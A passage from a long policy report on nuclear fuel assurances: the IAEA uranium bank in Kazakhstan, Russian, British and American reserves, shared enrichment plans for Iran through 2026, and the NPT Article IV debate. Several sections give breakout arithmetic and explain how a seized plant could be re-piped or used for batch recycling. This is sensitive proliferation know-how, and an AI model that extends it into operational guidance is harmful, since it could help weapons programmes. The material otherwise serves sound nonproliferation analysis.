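If the IAEA Director General agrees, the state signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank. Rauf expected the original purchase, including cylinders and transport packaging, to cost at least $130 million, or about $43 million per reload. The price of a withdrawal would depend on the market at the time, and could be high if the crisis that cut off the state's supply had also driven up prices. The state takes ownership of the fuel at the Ulba plant, and from there it must arrange transport and accept liability.

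The recipient state also agrees to use the uranium only to make fuel for the affected power plant, and not to enrich it further, re-export it or reprocess the used fuel without the IAEA's consent. Rauf judged these terms stricter than any national export controls. They matter because a 30-tonne reload of hexafluoride would give a state with centrifuges enough feed for about 45 significant quantities.

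Some supplier governments also wanted the right to approve each recipient of uranium that came from them. The IAEA secretariat refused, because a supplier with that right could have vetoed help to a state it had cut off. The model supply agreement still reflects the dispute. It makes the LEU subject to the conditions the agency needs to meet its obligations to the states where the uranium originated or was processed.

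Before a reactor can use the gas from the cylinders, a factory has to turn it into uranium oxide powder, press the powder into pellets, seal the pellets into rods and build the rods into assemblies for one particular reactor design. Kazakhstan now has some of this capacity. Ulba-FA made 471 assemblies in 2025, containing 214.7 tonnes of uranium, according to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Fuel Assemblies among the Country's Top-10 Export Commodities* (2026). That is more than twice the weight of the bank's stock, but the factory can help only customers whose reactors take the assemblies it makes. If a state's lost supplier was also the only maker of its assemblies, the state could have enough LEU for a reload and still be unable to refuel its reactor.

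None of the cut-offs described earlier would have met the bank's criteria. India had refused the required safeguards, Iran had no working power reactor, and Ukraine could still buy from Westinghouse.

### No effect on the market, no promise to stop enriching

The IAEA calls it a key principle that the bank must not distort the commercial market. For this reason the stock is small, and a state has to try every other source first and pay the full replacement cost. In normal times, then, the bank gives a government no discount, contract or fuel, only the knowledge that the reserve exists.

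The IAEA also decided that drawing on the bank would not affect a state's right to develop its own fuel cycle. This changed the original offer, which Sam Nunn, the former US senator who co-chaired NTI, described in 2006 as a reserve for countries that had chosen foreign fuel and "therefore have no indigenous enrichment facilities". The Board opened the bank to any member that met the safeguards conditions, including those with their own enrichment plants.

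The change made the bank more acceptable to governments that suspected a plan to take away their rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board usually decides by consensus, but these suspicions split it when it approved the similar Russian reserve in November 2009. Eight members voted against and three abstained, according to a diplomat quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*.

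The drawback is that the bank has no direct effect on latency. A state can build centrifuges, draw on the bank in an emergency and go on enriching. The bank can reduce latency only by persuading governments that they do not need a plant. According to Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان*, an article in an Emirati newspaper, former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz thinks it does this by making governments ask why they should pay for an expensive plant if an international reserve guarantees the fuel. But three reloads would give little assurance to a government planning ten reactors.

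### The Russian, British and American assurances

Russia set up its reserve at the Angarsk centre under an agreement signed in March 2010, before the IAEA had a bank. Russia pays for the 120 tonnes of LEU and its storage. The IAEA's *Russia Inaugurates World's First Low Enriched Uranium Reserve* describes the reserve as being for eligible members facing a "non-commercial disruption". The IAEA passes the LEU on at market prices, and Russia uses the proceeds to restock. Russia has given the agency authority in advance, so a transfer needs no new Russian decision on the recipient. But Russia holds the uranium until it delivers it to the IAEA at St Petersburg, so a customer in dispute with Russia would still depend on Russia to release it.

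Britain offered an export guarantee instead of a fuel reserve. It first proposed "enrichment bonds" in 2007 and developed this into the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, which the IAEA approved in March 2011. The model text is in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011). The supplier's government, the customer's government and the IAEA sign an agreement alongside an ordinary enrichment contract. The supplier's government then issues an export licence and promises not to suspend or revoke it for political reasons. The agreement lasts up to three years, and any supplier state may offer one.

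The exceptions weaken the guarantee. The supplier may revoke the licence if its international obligations or its "published export licensing standards" require it, and those standards include domestic law. The model text does not limit them to the standards in force at signature, so the American law of 1978, which changed the terms for existing customers, would seem to fall within the exception. A supplier that revokes the licence may also require the customer to return LEU already delivered, as soon as reasonably practicable, which could leave the customer with less fuel than under an ordinary contract. The guarantee does not cover fuel fabrication, which the proposal mentions only as a possible future extension.

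The United States created the American Assured Fuel Supply in August 2011 by diluting surplus HEU from its weapons programme to reactor grade. It is the only one of the four assurances that also removed weapons-usable material. It holds roughly 230 tonnes, the largest of the three stocks. The United States still controls the reserve, and both American utilities and foreign customers can use it.

| Assurance | Owner | Size | Trigger | Uses so far |
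|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, Ust-Kamenogorsk | IAEA | 90 tonnes | Exceptional disruption, with no other source of LEU | None; no requests, according to the operator |
| Russian reserve, Angarsk | Russia | 120 tonnes | Non-commercial disruption | None reported |
| British guarantee | No stock; a promise by the supplier's government | Whatever the supply contract covers | In force from signature, for up to three years | None reported |
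| American Assured Fuel Supply | United States | About 230 tonnes | Supply disruption at home or abroad | None reported |

### The record of use

The evidence is best for the IAEA bank. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* quotes a statement from the Ulba plant that nobody had requested the reserve since it opened in December 2019. The article cites a news agency report of 21 August but gives no year.

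More recent evidence also suggests that no state has drawn on the IAEA's bank, though it doesn't address requests directly. In January 2026, Vologodskaya's article *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений*, in the newspaper Kazakhstanskaya Pravda, described the warehouse as still holding all 60 cylinders. Inspectors had tested 24 of them in 2023 and the other 36 in 2024. The bank could in theory have supplied fuel and then been fully restocked, but the IAEA would almost certainly have announced its first use.

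The only evidence that the Russian, British and American assurances have gone unused is that nobody appears to have reported a use. NTI (2010) noted that no state had signed an agreement to draw on the Russian reserve by March of that year, but the reserve had only just been created. A British-style guarantee could also be in force without attracting much attention, since it consists of a contract and an export licence.

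Supporters can read the lack of withdrawals as success, because a reserve that deterred every cutoff would never have to release any uranium. A supplier that stops deliveries for political reasons wants the customer to give in before its reactors run out of fuel. If the customer can get a reload from the IAEA, the threat is weaker, and the supplier may not make it.

John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, took the opposite view when the Board approved the bank. He said in World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* that nobody had explained how a country that kept its commitments could be denied fuel by other governments and then get it from those same governments through the IAEA. The finished bank partly resolves this objection, because the agency owns the uranium and the Director General can release it without asking the suppliers. But events so far have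 supported Ritch's doubt that a compliant country would ever be cut off in this way.

His reading has more support. The bank could have deterred cut-offs only if suppliers were considering them against states that met the IAEA's conditions, and such cases were already rare before the bank existed. Three reloads would also do little to reduce a supplier's leverage over a country with a dozen reactors. The deterrence argument is stronger for a country with one or two reactors and a single supplier, such as Armenia, because the bank's fuel would last it for years. The record can't rule out deterrence, though, because nobody can observe a threat that a supplier decided not to make.

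### Transit and the years since 2022

Kazakhstan is landlocked, and its nuclear exports have traditionally left by rail through Russia to St Petersburg, several thousand kilometres away. The IAEA signed a transit agreement with Rosatom in June 2015. Under it, Rosatom must ensure that the agency's uranium crosses Russia safely and on time, and Russia may not interfere with the cargo or tax it. According to Al Bayan, a similar agreement with China followed in April 2017, opening a route to the east.

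Orano's 2019 delivery tested the Russian route. The uranium went by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Ust-Kamenogorsk, which took more than four weeks. Marta Ferrari, who ran the project for the IAEA, said the delivery gave the agency confidence that it could use the same route for a customer.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed which states might need the bank and how they would get fuel from it. Russia is the supplier whose loss would hurt most customers. A state that Russia cut off would have to ask Russia to carry the replacement fuel or send it through China. Refusing to carry it would breach Russia's agreement with the IAEA, a more serious step than ending a commercial contract, but a government that had already cut off a customer might do it anyway. The Chinese route is therefore the bank's main protection against a Russian cutoff, its most likely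 emergency. No customer has yet used either route.

The war has done no visible harm to the bank itself. When the cylinders needed recertifying, the IAEA's contractors checked them by ultrasound, so the plant did not have to empty and refill them. In September 2025 three agency staff and three outside experts reviewed safety and security on site. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) reports that they were pleased and made recommendations.

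The bank has since drawn attention as a possible store for Iran's enriched uranium, a purpose it was not designed for. In 2026 Kazakhstan told the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, that it was willing to take Iran's stock of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% if Tehran and Washington reached a deal, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Kazakhstan ready to store Irans enriched uranium*. Al Bayan cites specialists who warn that the bank is not legally equipped to take it. The host agreement limits the bank to 60 cylinders of uranium enriched to at most 4.95%, and all 60 places are full, so Iran's uranium would need a separate agreement, a separate store and new funding.

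## A shared plant on a distrusted state's soil: black boxes and the Iran proposals

Iran got no fuel from its share in Eurodif, and Iranian leaders have since preferred to let foreigners invest in an enrichment plant in Iran. As at any shared plant, the host could expel the foreign staff and keep the machines. The 1946 board accepted that risk because every rival would have had a similar plant to fall back on. Recreating that balance in the Middle East would mean giving several more states the means to make bomb material. Proposals for Iran have therefore relied for protection on the machines themselves, the legal status of the site, or the presence of foreign partners.

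A plant big enough for partners to want its output would leave far less than a year's warning if the host began making weapons material, especially with low-enriched uranium (LEU) on the site. By the earlier worked example, a host starting from natural uranium would need a full year to make one significant quantity only if the plant's capacity were about 5,400 SWU a year, enough to make a twenty-third of the fuel for one large reactor. In *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, the Princeton researcher Alexander Glaser (2009) estimated that a plant for a single reactor, of the kind Iran was then planning at Natanz, could turn LEU into enough weapons-grade uranium for four bombs in little more than a week.

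### What a sealed centrifuge hides

Black-box supply means a plant's operators use equipment they cannot open, copy or build. URENCO and Orano already enrich uranium on these terms. The supplier makes the centrifuges and assembles them on site. Glaser thinks this protects the most sensitive parts fairly well. The rotor, the bearings and the scoops that draw off the gas sit inside an outer casing, and the machines need no maintenance, so nobody at the plant has a reason to open one.

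A host that cut open a black-boxed centrifuge would learn some of the design, but not the manufacturing methods and fine tolerances that make an advanced centrifuge reliable, so building a working copy could still take years. Khan, by contrast, left the Netherlands with drawings and the names of firms that could make the parts.

Operators still learn a lot from a sealed plant. According to Glaser, they can easily work out how fast the rotors spin, how much gas each machine takes, how well it separates the isotopes and how much uranium it holds, all of which the makers treat as secret. They also learn most of the principles behind the cascades and become skilled at running them over time. Those skills would be useful in a secret plant, whatever machines it contained.

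Sealing does not stop a host from using centrifuges it has seized. The changes that turn a fuel plant into a weapons plant are made in the pipes outside the casings. The host can re-pipe the cascades, or run LEU through them again in batches, without knowing what is inside the machines. Glaser estimates that re-piping may take several weeks, while batch recycling can start within days.

Nobody has tried black-box supply in a country that the supplier distrusts. Russia has exported small plants to China as black boxes since the 1990s, and the Enrichment Technology Company has supplied plants in the United States and France the same way. All three countries already had nuclear weapons, so their suppliers had little reason to plan for the host government seizing a plant. Glaser was unsure whether any supplier would do the same for partners it did not know well, since it would risk its secrets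 and create a competitor.

### Disabling a seized plant

A supplier could also build in a way to disable the machines. Centrifuges are well suited to this because their rotors spin so fast that running them at the wrong speed can wreck them, and their motors need a precisely controlled high-frequency current. The supplier might keep control of the software, require a new code every few weeks, or fit a device that crashes the rotors when someone tampers with the machines. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged centrifuges at Natanz around 2010 largely by changing their speed, showed that outsiders can do this without the owner's consent.

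A remote disabling device is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A host planning a seizure could first cut the data link and connect its own power supplies. The supplier could make the device act whenever it lost contact, but then a power failure or cyberattack might destroy a lawful plant. The host would also be giving a foreign company the means to end its fuel supply during a dispute, and fear of that is a main reason governments give for wanting a plant at home. The states that accepted such a device would probably be those that raised little concern about proliferation.

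### A site under international jurisdiction

Germany proposed that a host country donate land and that the IAEA acquire sovereign rights over it, including the rights needed to permit an enrichment plant there. German foreign minister Frank-Walter Steinmeier raised the idea in a newspaper interview in September 2006, and Germany submitted it to the IAEA in 2007. The proposal was later called the Multilateral Enrichment Sanctuary Project.

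In Glaser's account of the plan, a group of states other than the host would form a commercial company to finance, build and run the plant, and no member could own a majority. An existing centrifuge maker would supply the machines as black boxes. The IAEA would regulate and inspect the plant and control a revolving stock of LEU, which it could release to any state that met criteria agreed in advance. All the participating states would keep the right to enrich at home. Germany wanted a host that was politically stable, had good infrastructure and was acceptable to most governments, preferably one without enrichment of its own.

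That last preference would probably do more for security than the IAEA's legal title, since soldiers can occupy extraterritorial land as easily as any other. Glaser observes that nothing would prevent a host from nationalising a multinational plant. But if the host had never enriched uranium and its citizens did not work in the plant, its own people could not run the sealed machines it seized. Its breakout time would then include the time needed to find or train operators, whereas Iran has had such people for more than twenty years.

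Glaser considered the German plan one of the less realistic proposals of its time but valued it as a model. He thought a supplier outside the United States, Western Europe and Russia might persuade doubtful states that fuel guarantees were not a way to take away their rights. But every participant had reason to wait for the others, because investors needed a site, a host needed investors, and both needed a centrifuge maker, which had little to gain. There was also no commercial pressure to build, since he estimated that existing and forthcoming plants would meet at least three-quarters of the world's enrichment demand up to 2030. Nobody has built a plant on the German model.

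### The first offers, 2005 to 2008

In September 2005 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, told the UN General Assembly that Iran was ready to take foreign companies, public or private, as partners in enrichment on its soil. Western governments wanted Iran to stop enriching and did not accept the offer. Nephew and Clawson note in the Washington Institute's *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* that Washington had previously refused any consortium that involved large-scale enrichment inside Iran.

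Russia made a different offer that autumn. Iran would turn its uranium into hexafluoride gas, a joint company would enrich the gas in Russia, and the fuel would come back to Iran. The plan would have kept all centrifuges out of Iran while giving Iranian industry some of the work. Iran refused to give up enrichment research at home and, after negotiating into March 2006, dropped the offer. A month later it announced that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade for the first time. Russia reused the idea at Angarsk.

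The most detailed plan for a shared plant inside Iran came from Geoffrey Forden, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and John Thomson, a retired British diplomat. They published it in 2006 and revised it in May 2007. As Glaser summarises it, a multinational enterprise would own and manage the plant at Natanz, and one of the established centrifuge makers would supply modern machines in phases. This addressed a commercial weakness, because foreign investors, as Glaser also saw, would have little interest in Iran's outdated machines.

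It would also have made a seizure more dangerous. European centrifuges each do 40 to 100 SWU a year, while Iran's first model did roughly one. A captured hall of European machines would therefore make bomb material dozens of times faster than the same number of Iranian ones, and sealed casings would not slow it down. The case for the plan was strongest in 2006, when Iran had few machines running and foreign managers might have limited what it built next, and it weakened as Iran added cascades on its own.

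Iran's Arab neighbours preferred a shared plant outside Iran. In late 2007 the Saudi foreign minister, Saud al-Faisal, proposed a consortium that would supply the whole Middle East from a neutral country outside the region, and Iran replied that it would not stop its own programme. In 2008 Iran proposed fuel consortia in various parts of the world, "including in Iran". No location suited both sides. The 2015 nuclear agreement did not include a consortium.

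### The Gulf plan and the talks of 2025

Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, and Frank von Hippel, the physicist who had argued for multinational control in 2011, revived the idea in 2023, after that agreement had broken down. The Hong Kong newspaper Ming Pao described the plan in *外媒：伊朗提出與沙特阿聯酋合作濃縮鈾元素* (2025), drawing on reports in The Guardian and The New York Times. Iran's existing nuclear facilities would serve as the base, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would fund the project as shareholders. Enrichment would return to the 2015 limit of 3.67% uranium-235.

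The two Gulf states would also have gained access to Iranian nuclear technology. URENCO's partners shared technology too, but they were allies, and none of them has since sought a bomb. The same terms in the Gulf would have given two more states a start in enrichment while leaving Iran's capacity in place. A black-box rule, with Iran as the supplier, could have kept the technology from spreading, but the shareholders would then have got little for their money beyond fuel they could buy elsewhere.

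A 3.67% enrichment limit slows breakout less than its prominence in negotiations suggests. By the formula used earlier, producing a significant quantity of 90% uranium takes about 1,460 SWU from 3.67% material, compared with 1,300 from 4.5% material. The lower limit would lengthen the time the one-reactor plant needs from slightly under four days to slightly over four. The 2015 agreement achieved its one-year breakout time by also limiting the number of centrifuges and the size of the uranium stockpile, and a commercial consortium would want more of both.

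Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, proposed a version of the plan to the Americans on 11 May 2025, at the fourth round of talks in Oman. Four Iranian officials told The New York Times that it included American investment as well as Arab partners. The proposal was an alternative to the American demand that Iran dismantle its programme, and it would have kept Iranian centrifuges running. After the talks, Araghchi flew to Dubai to see the Emirati foreign minister.

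On 31 May the United States responded by proposing its own regional consortium. American officials reportedly wanted the plant outside Iran, and Iranian enrichment to end once the plant was working. Until then, Iran might have been able to keep enriching for a time, according to a New York Times report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some uranium enrichment*. Iranian officials said they would consider a consortium only if it operated inside Iran. Both governments had accepted the word "consortium", but they still disagreed about location, as Iran and its critics had in 2006.

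The negotiators had planned a sixth round of talks for mid-June. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in 20 years. Israel attacked the next day, the United States joined in later that month, and the war lasted twelve days. Since then, Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that were hit, according to Boston 25 News' *UN nuclear agency members draft resolution reporting Iran*.

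### The stockpile and the war of 2026

Nobody outside Iran knows how much of its 60% enriched uranium survived the 2025 strikes, and no shared plant could solve that problem. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the attacks began. With tails at 20%, producing one significant quantity of 90% uranium would take about 49 kg of this material and only 62 SWU. The full 440.9 kg would yield about nine significant quantities, close to the ten bombs that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has mentioned.

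The secret 5,000 SWU-a-year plant in the earlier example needed about three months starting from LEU, but would need less than five days starting from 60% enriched uranium. Even if foreign partners watched every centrifuge at a declared plant, that route would remain open unless someone also accounted for the 60% uranium.

During talks in February 2026, Iranian officials reportedly offered to export part of the stock, dilute the rest and join a regional enrichment consortium if Washington recognised Iran's right to enrich. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum of understanding in June. According to Al-Monitor's *Iran says draft US deal includes oil sanctions waiver* (2026), an Iranian official said the draft left the final deal to 60 days of further talks. Fighting resumed about two weeks after the June agreement, according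 to Araghchi.

From then on, the reported proposals dealt with the stockpile, Iran's own enrichment and the Strait of Hormuz, the oil route that Iran had closed. In *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026), sources said Iran was willing both to dilute its highly enriched uranium and to transfer it to a third party. A draft described in Business Standard's *US-Iran draft proposes uranium transfer, reopening Hormuz within 7 days* listed dilution and transfer as alternatives. It also included China as a possible guarantor and independent checks before each phase.

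Al-Monitor's *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026) reports that on 5 November a senior Iranian official said Tehran had sent Washington a nuclear proposal through Qatar and would discuss it only after the United States had met seven demands. The report most favourable to Iran came four days later. In *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, Weiss (2026) cites the Saudi channel Al Arabiya for a Pakistani and Qatari plan under which Iran would enrich to 3.67% on its own territory, dilute its 60% uranium, perhaps with a third country's help, and readmit inspectors. Later that month, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, the same channel reported that Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stock and not resume enrichment. The two Al Arabiya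 reports conflict unless the American position hardened between them, and neither Washington nor Tehran has confirmed either one.

None of these published accounts of the autumn drafts mentions a consortium. The closest they come is a third country that would receive or dilute the uranium. Nobody has disclosed the contents of the Iranian proposal of 5 November, or of the mediators' "concrete proposals" reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*, so either could include a consortium. If either does, no side has thought it important enough to leak.

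The idea has faded for good reasons. The 60% stock is the most urgent danger, and moving or diluting it requires no shared company. Iran also has fewer likely partners now, and Saudi engineers will not be working at Natanz soon. Iran has repeatedly fired drones and missiles at Gulf states during the war, according to The Business Times' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026), and in August Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan and Turkey.

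By the beginning of December the talks had been deadlocked for months, although Qatar and Pakistan were still carrying messages. Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026) reports that Araghchi called keeping the uranium in Iran one of his country's red lines but still hoped for a "fair solution". RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports the same position, which is hard to reconcile with what Harisi's sources described in September. Arab News' *Iran says Pakistan, Qatar still relaying proposals to US* reports that Washington wanted the first round of negotiations to include the nuclear programme, while Tehran wanted the blockade of its ports lifted first.

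The New York Times has reported that a growing number of Iranian clerics and officials want their leaders to drop the pledge not to seek nuclear weapons. A shared plant makes sense only if the government is content to keep the option of building such weapons without acting on it, and the war may be changing that.

### What foreign partners would add

In June 2025, days before the first strikes, Richard Nephew, a former American deputy special envoy for Iran, and Patrick Clawson of the Washington Institute called consortia "face-saving steps rather than cure-alls". In their view, the danger comes from any enrichment capacity inside Iran, whoever owns or runs it. They argue that Washington should judge any deal as if Iran could seize every centrifuge and every kilogram of stored uranium, and should give no credit for financial, political or legal restrictions.

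They also doubted that foreign staff would be an effective safeguard, since even American inspectors might become hostages and human shields if Iran decided to make a bomb. They wanted Iran barred from advanced centrifuges and foreign technical help, with or without a consortium, which rules out the central feature of the Forden and Thomson plan. They saw no commercial need either, because the region's nuclear power programmes were too undeveloped to require more fuel or already had suppliers.

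Supporters of a shared plant reply that foreign engineers would notice misuse and make it riskier. Under the Mousavian and von Hippel plan, Saudi and Emirati staff could be in the plant, so other governments would not have to rely on IAEA inspectors alone. This argument has some force because Iran has kept inspectors out of the damaged sites for a year and a half. An engineer who works in the control room every day would see re-piping or an unexplained shipment sooner than a visiting inspector. The engineer's government would also have its own reasons to raise the alarm, whereas an IAEA finding has to pass through a 35-member board.

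A government that can expel inspectors can also expel the foreign engineers at a shared plant, and their departure would give new warning only if there had been none already. Staff at a declared plant also would not see a secret one. The 2015 agreement's special monitoring of centrifuge parts and uranium was aimed more directly at the danger of secret plants, and Nephew and Clawson want any new deal to keep monitoring that rigorous.

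The political deterrent is harder to judge. Seizing a plant partly owned by Saudi Arabia and the Emirates would turn two neighbours against Iran at once. In peacetime that might deter a government that valued their trade and goodwill. But a government is most likely to want a bomb quickly when it is under attack, and in 2026 Iran fired on Gulf states while under attack. Those states did not co-own a plant with Iran, so the case is not conclusive, but it suggests that the deterrent would be weakest during an attack, when it was most needed.

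The critics are right about breakout time, and their rule of giving a consortium no credit for lengthening it is a sound way to set limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks. But they may undervalue face-saving. Iranian leaders have for two decades refused any deal that looks like surrendering the right to enrich, and a jointly owned plant might let them accept limits they would otherwise reject. Those limits would still have to provide all the added warning time, and a consortium whose members expected to earn money from enrichment would press to loosen them.

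### Four layouts compared

The proposals since 2005 use four layouts. The partners could own a plant in Iran together, as Iran has wanted, or put it in another country, as the Saudis suggested in 2007. They could divide the stages, with Iran converting uranium to gas and others enriching it, as Russia offered. Or they could apply the German idea to a leased site on Iranian soil, with sealed machines and foreign operators. The comparison below assumes a plant able to fuel one reactor and leaves out Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which would shorten the time in every row.

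| Layout | Iran's breakout time if it breaks the agreement | Effect on secret copying |
|---|---|---|
| Shared plant in Iran | About four days for each significant quantity from LEU, or 16 from natural uranium, once the operators have adapted the cascades | None; Iranian staff keep building and running centrifuges, and foreign partners may learn from them |
| Leased site in Iran, sealed machines | Probably some weeks longer, while Iranians take over unfamiliar equipment; much longer only if a disabling device works | Protects the supplier's design fairly well, but not the designs Iran already has |
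| Divided stages, enrichment abroad | Set by the centrifuges Iran keeps at home; if it keeps none, the time needed to build a plant | Iran learns nothing new about centrifuges but has uranium gas to feed a secret plant |
| Plant elsewhere, Iran a shareholder | The same as for divided stages, with no Iranian supply of gas if conversion also moves abroad | Iran learns nothing new; the new host gains a plant, and knowledge too unless the machines are sealed |

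The third and fourth layouts lengthen Iran's breakout time only if Iran also stops enriching at home. If it keeps its own centrifuges, a share in a plant abroad leaves its timetable unchanged, as its share in Eurodif did. The two layouts differ in whether Iran has a conversion plant. Glaser notes that inspectors may be able to infer a secret enrichment plant by tracking flows of hexafluoride, as long as the state is not also making the gas in secret. If a country has no lawful reason to make hexafluoride, any production would give it away, but if it has a lawful conversion plant, inspectors have to detect the diversion of six tonnes of natural uranium from a much larger flow.

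A leased site would slow a weapons effort less in Iran than in a country that has never built a centrifuge. Iran has its own designs, its own suppliers and a generation of trained operators, so sealing a foreign machine would only keep it from copying a better design. A newcomer with none of these would face a real delay after seizing a black-box plant, and would have little to copy if it tried to build a second one in secret. Iran has turned down the arrangements that would add most to its breakout time, because they work only if it gives up enrichment at home.

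## Offers of fuel in return for giving up enrichment

Iran already had centrifuges when other governments asked it to stop enriching. Between 2004 and 2006, the main sellers of enrichment offered a similar trade to countries without centrifuges, to keep most of them from reaching Iran's position. They would guarantee fuel to any state that promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel.

### The expert report of 2005

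In June 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei asked a group of international experts how several states might share control of the fuel cycle. The group published its answer in February 2005 as *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, an IAEA report usually cited as INFCIRC/640.

The experts arranged their options as steps that governments could take gradually, starting with the easiest, rather than ranking them by merit. Governments would first back long-term commercial contracts, then set up supply guarantees involving the IAEA, such as a fuel bank. After that, the owners of national plants could bring in foreign partners, and groups of states could build new joint plants. If nuclear power expanded a great deal, regions might eventually run their fuel cycles together.

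Under the supply guarantees, suppliers would hold enrichment capacity ready for a state that had agreed not to build its own. If the IAEA acted as guarantor, it would probably also require the state to adopt the Additional Protocol. The state's promise would last "at least for the duration of the respective supply contract", so it could take up enrichment once the contract ended.

The experts did not say how much research a state could do during its contract. A government could therefore spend 15 years improving centrifuges in a laboratory without breaking its promise, and end the contract much closer to a bomb than when it began.

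The experts also saw that many customers had little need for a guarantee. One Finnish power plant had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies in two years. The experts acknowledged that other countries might have better reason to worry.

### What the suppliers offered

President George W. Bush had already proposed a stricter version. In a speech in Washington on 11 February 2004, a week after Khan's televised confession, he asked exporting countries to ensure that states which renounced enrichment and reprocessing could buy reactor fuel at reasonable cost. He set no end date. He also called on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states with common rules, to refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country without "full-scale, functioning" plants. A government that turned down the fuel guarantee would still face the export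 ban, and would have to develop centrifuges alone or buy them on the black market, as Khan's customers had.

The Bush administration returned to the idea in February 2006 with the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership (GNEP), a long-term programme that also aimed to develop new ways of recycling used fuel. Ruchkin writes in *International Uranium Enrichment Center in Angarsk* that, under GNEP, a group of advanced nuclear states would guarantee fuel and related services to countries that agreed not to invest in enrichment or reprocessing.

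Six supplier states (France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and the United States) made a more specific offer that June, based on a plan the World Nuclear Association had published a month earlier. Customers would keep buying on the market. If a government stopped its companies from honouring a contract for political reasons, and the IAEA activated the backup arrangement, the other enrichment companies would supply the customer instead. A reserve of LEU would be the last resort. The six governments backed the companies' promises with their own and kept the industry's condition that customers not enrich uranium.

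| Proposal | What a state would get | What it would give up | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush's speech, 2004 | Reliable access to fuel at reasonable cost | Enrichment and reprocessing | No end date |
| IAEA experts, 2005 | Supply guarantees, possibly through the IAEA | Building or running enrichment and reprocessing plants | At least the length of the supply contract |
| GNEP, 2006 | Fuel and related services from a group of advanced states | Investment in enrichment and reprocessing | As long as it wanted the services |
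| Six suppliers, 2006 | Replacement enrichment after a political cut-off, then a reserve | Enrichment | As long as it wanted the cover |

The six-supplier guarantee would have been weakest for the customers most likely to need it. Four of the six governments were European allies of the United States, so a country in a serious dispute with the United States might have found only Russia willing to supply it. For everyone else, the guarantee would have backed up a fuel market that, as Ruchkin notes, the proposals described as working well.

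### Does Article IV cover enrichment?

States that objected to these conditions relied on Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which protects the right to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". Whether this right covers enrichment depends on several separate claims.

One argument for a right to enrich under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is that making reactor fuel counts as producing nuclear energy. American officials have often resisted this argument. In October 2013 Wendy Sherman, the lead American negotiator with Iran, told a Senate committee that Article IV does not mention enrichment. It does not mention reactors or uranium mines either, and nobody concludes that parties may not have them. Article III, which covers safeguards, is stronger evidence for the right. It sets conditions for exporting equipment for the "production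 of special fissionable material" to states without nuclear weapons for peaceful purposes. Enriched uranium is such a material, so the drafters evidently expected some of those states to make it under inspection.

Both sides also agree that enrichment must have a peaceful purpose, but they disagree about who decides whether it does. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects only activities that conform with the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. A government that enriches uranium with no reactors to fuel invites suspicion, but suspicion does not establish a violation, and the treaty sets no test of economic need. The IAEA experts concluded that a party in good standing faces no legal barrier to carrying out the whole fuel cycle itself, and that the negotiators worded Article IV specifically to block later attempts to narrow it.

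A right to enrich does not in itself include a right to buy centrifuges, but Article IV also commits parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment and knowledge. Many states without nuclear weapons read this as a duty on suppliers, and the experts recorded these states' complaint that export restrictions had upset the treaty's balance. Suppliers can answer that the word "possible" lets them refuse a sale that might help someone build a bomb. Under that reading, Bush's proposed export ban would have been consistent with the treaty, but it would have made the right to enrich much less valuable to a country without its own centrifuge industry.

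A state can also choose not to use a right, so promising not to enrich in exchange for fuel is compatible with Article IV, even on the broadest reading. A rule that imposed this promise on every state would not be compatible, and the experts thought it would change the "bargain" on which the treaty rests.

### Old plants and new ones

Article IV also requires that parties enjoy the right "without discrimination". Bush's rule would have treated countries differently depending on whether they already had an enrichment plant, regardless of their inspection records. The Netherlands, with one power reactor, could have gone on enriching and buying new equipment, while South Korea, with about twenty, could not have bought its first centrifuge.

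States without nuclear weapons had not agreed to be divided into those that could keep enriching and those asked to give it up, and a fuel guarantee offered the second group little in return. Supporters of the division can argue that each extra plant adds danger, and that it is much easier not to build a plant than to close one. They can also point out that the treaty itself sorts states by date, with its 1967 cut-off for nuclear-weapon states. But governments accepted that earlier division by signing the treaty, and they received Article IV and a promise to work towards disarmament in return.

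ElBaradei proposed to remove the distinction through a plan that Yudin describes. Governments would first assure fuel supplies, then place all new enrichment and reprocessing plants under multilateral control, and finally convert the existing ones. ElBaradei thought governments would first need a treaty ending the production of fissile material for weapons. The IAEA experts had likewise expected states without nuclear weapons to accept a binding rule only if it applied to everybody and followed further steps towards disarmament. ElBaradei's plan answers the charge of discrimination much better than Bush's proposal did, but it would also have required the nuclear-weapon states to give something up, and no negotiation on those terms followed.

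### How the condition disappeared

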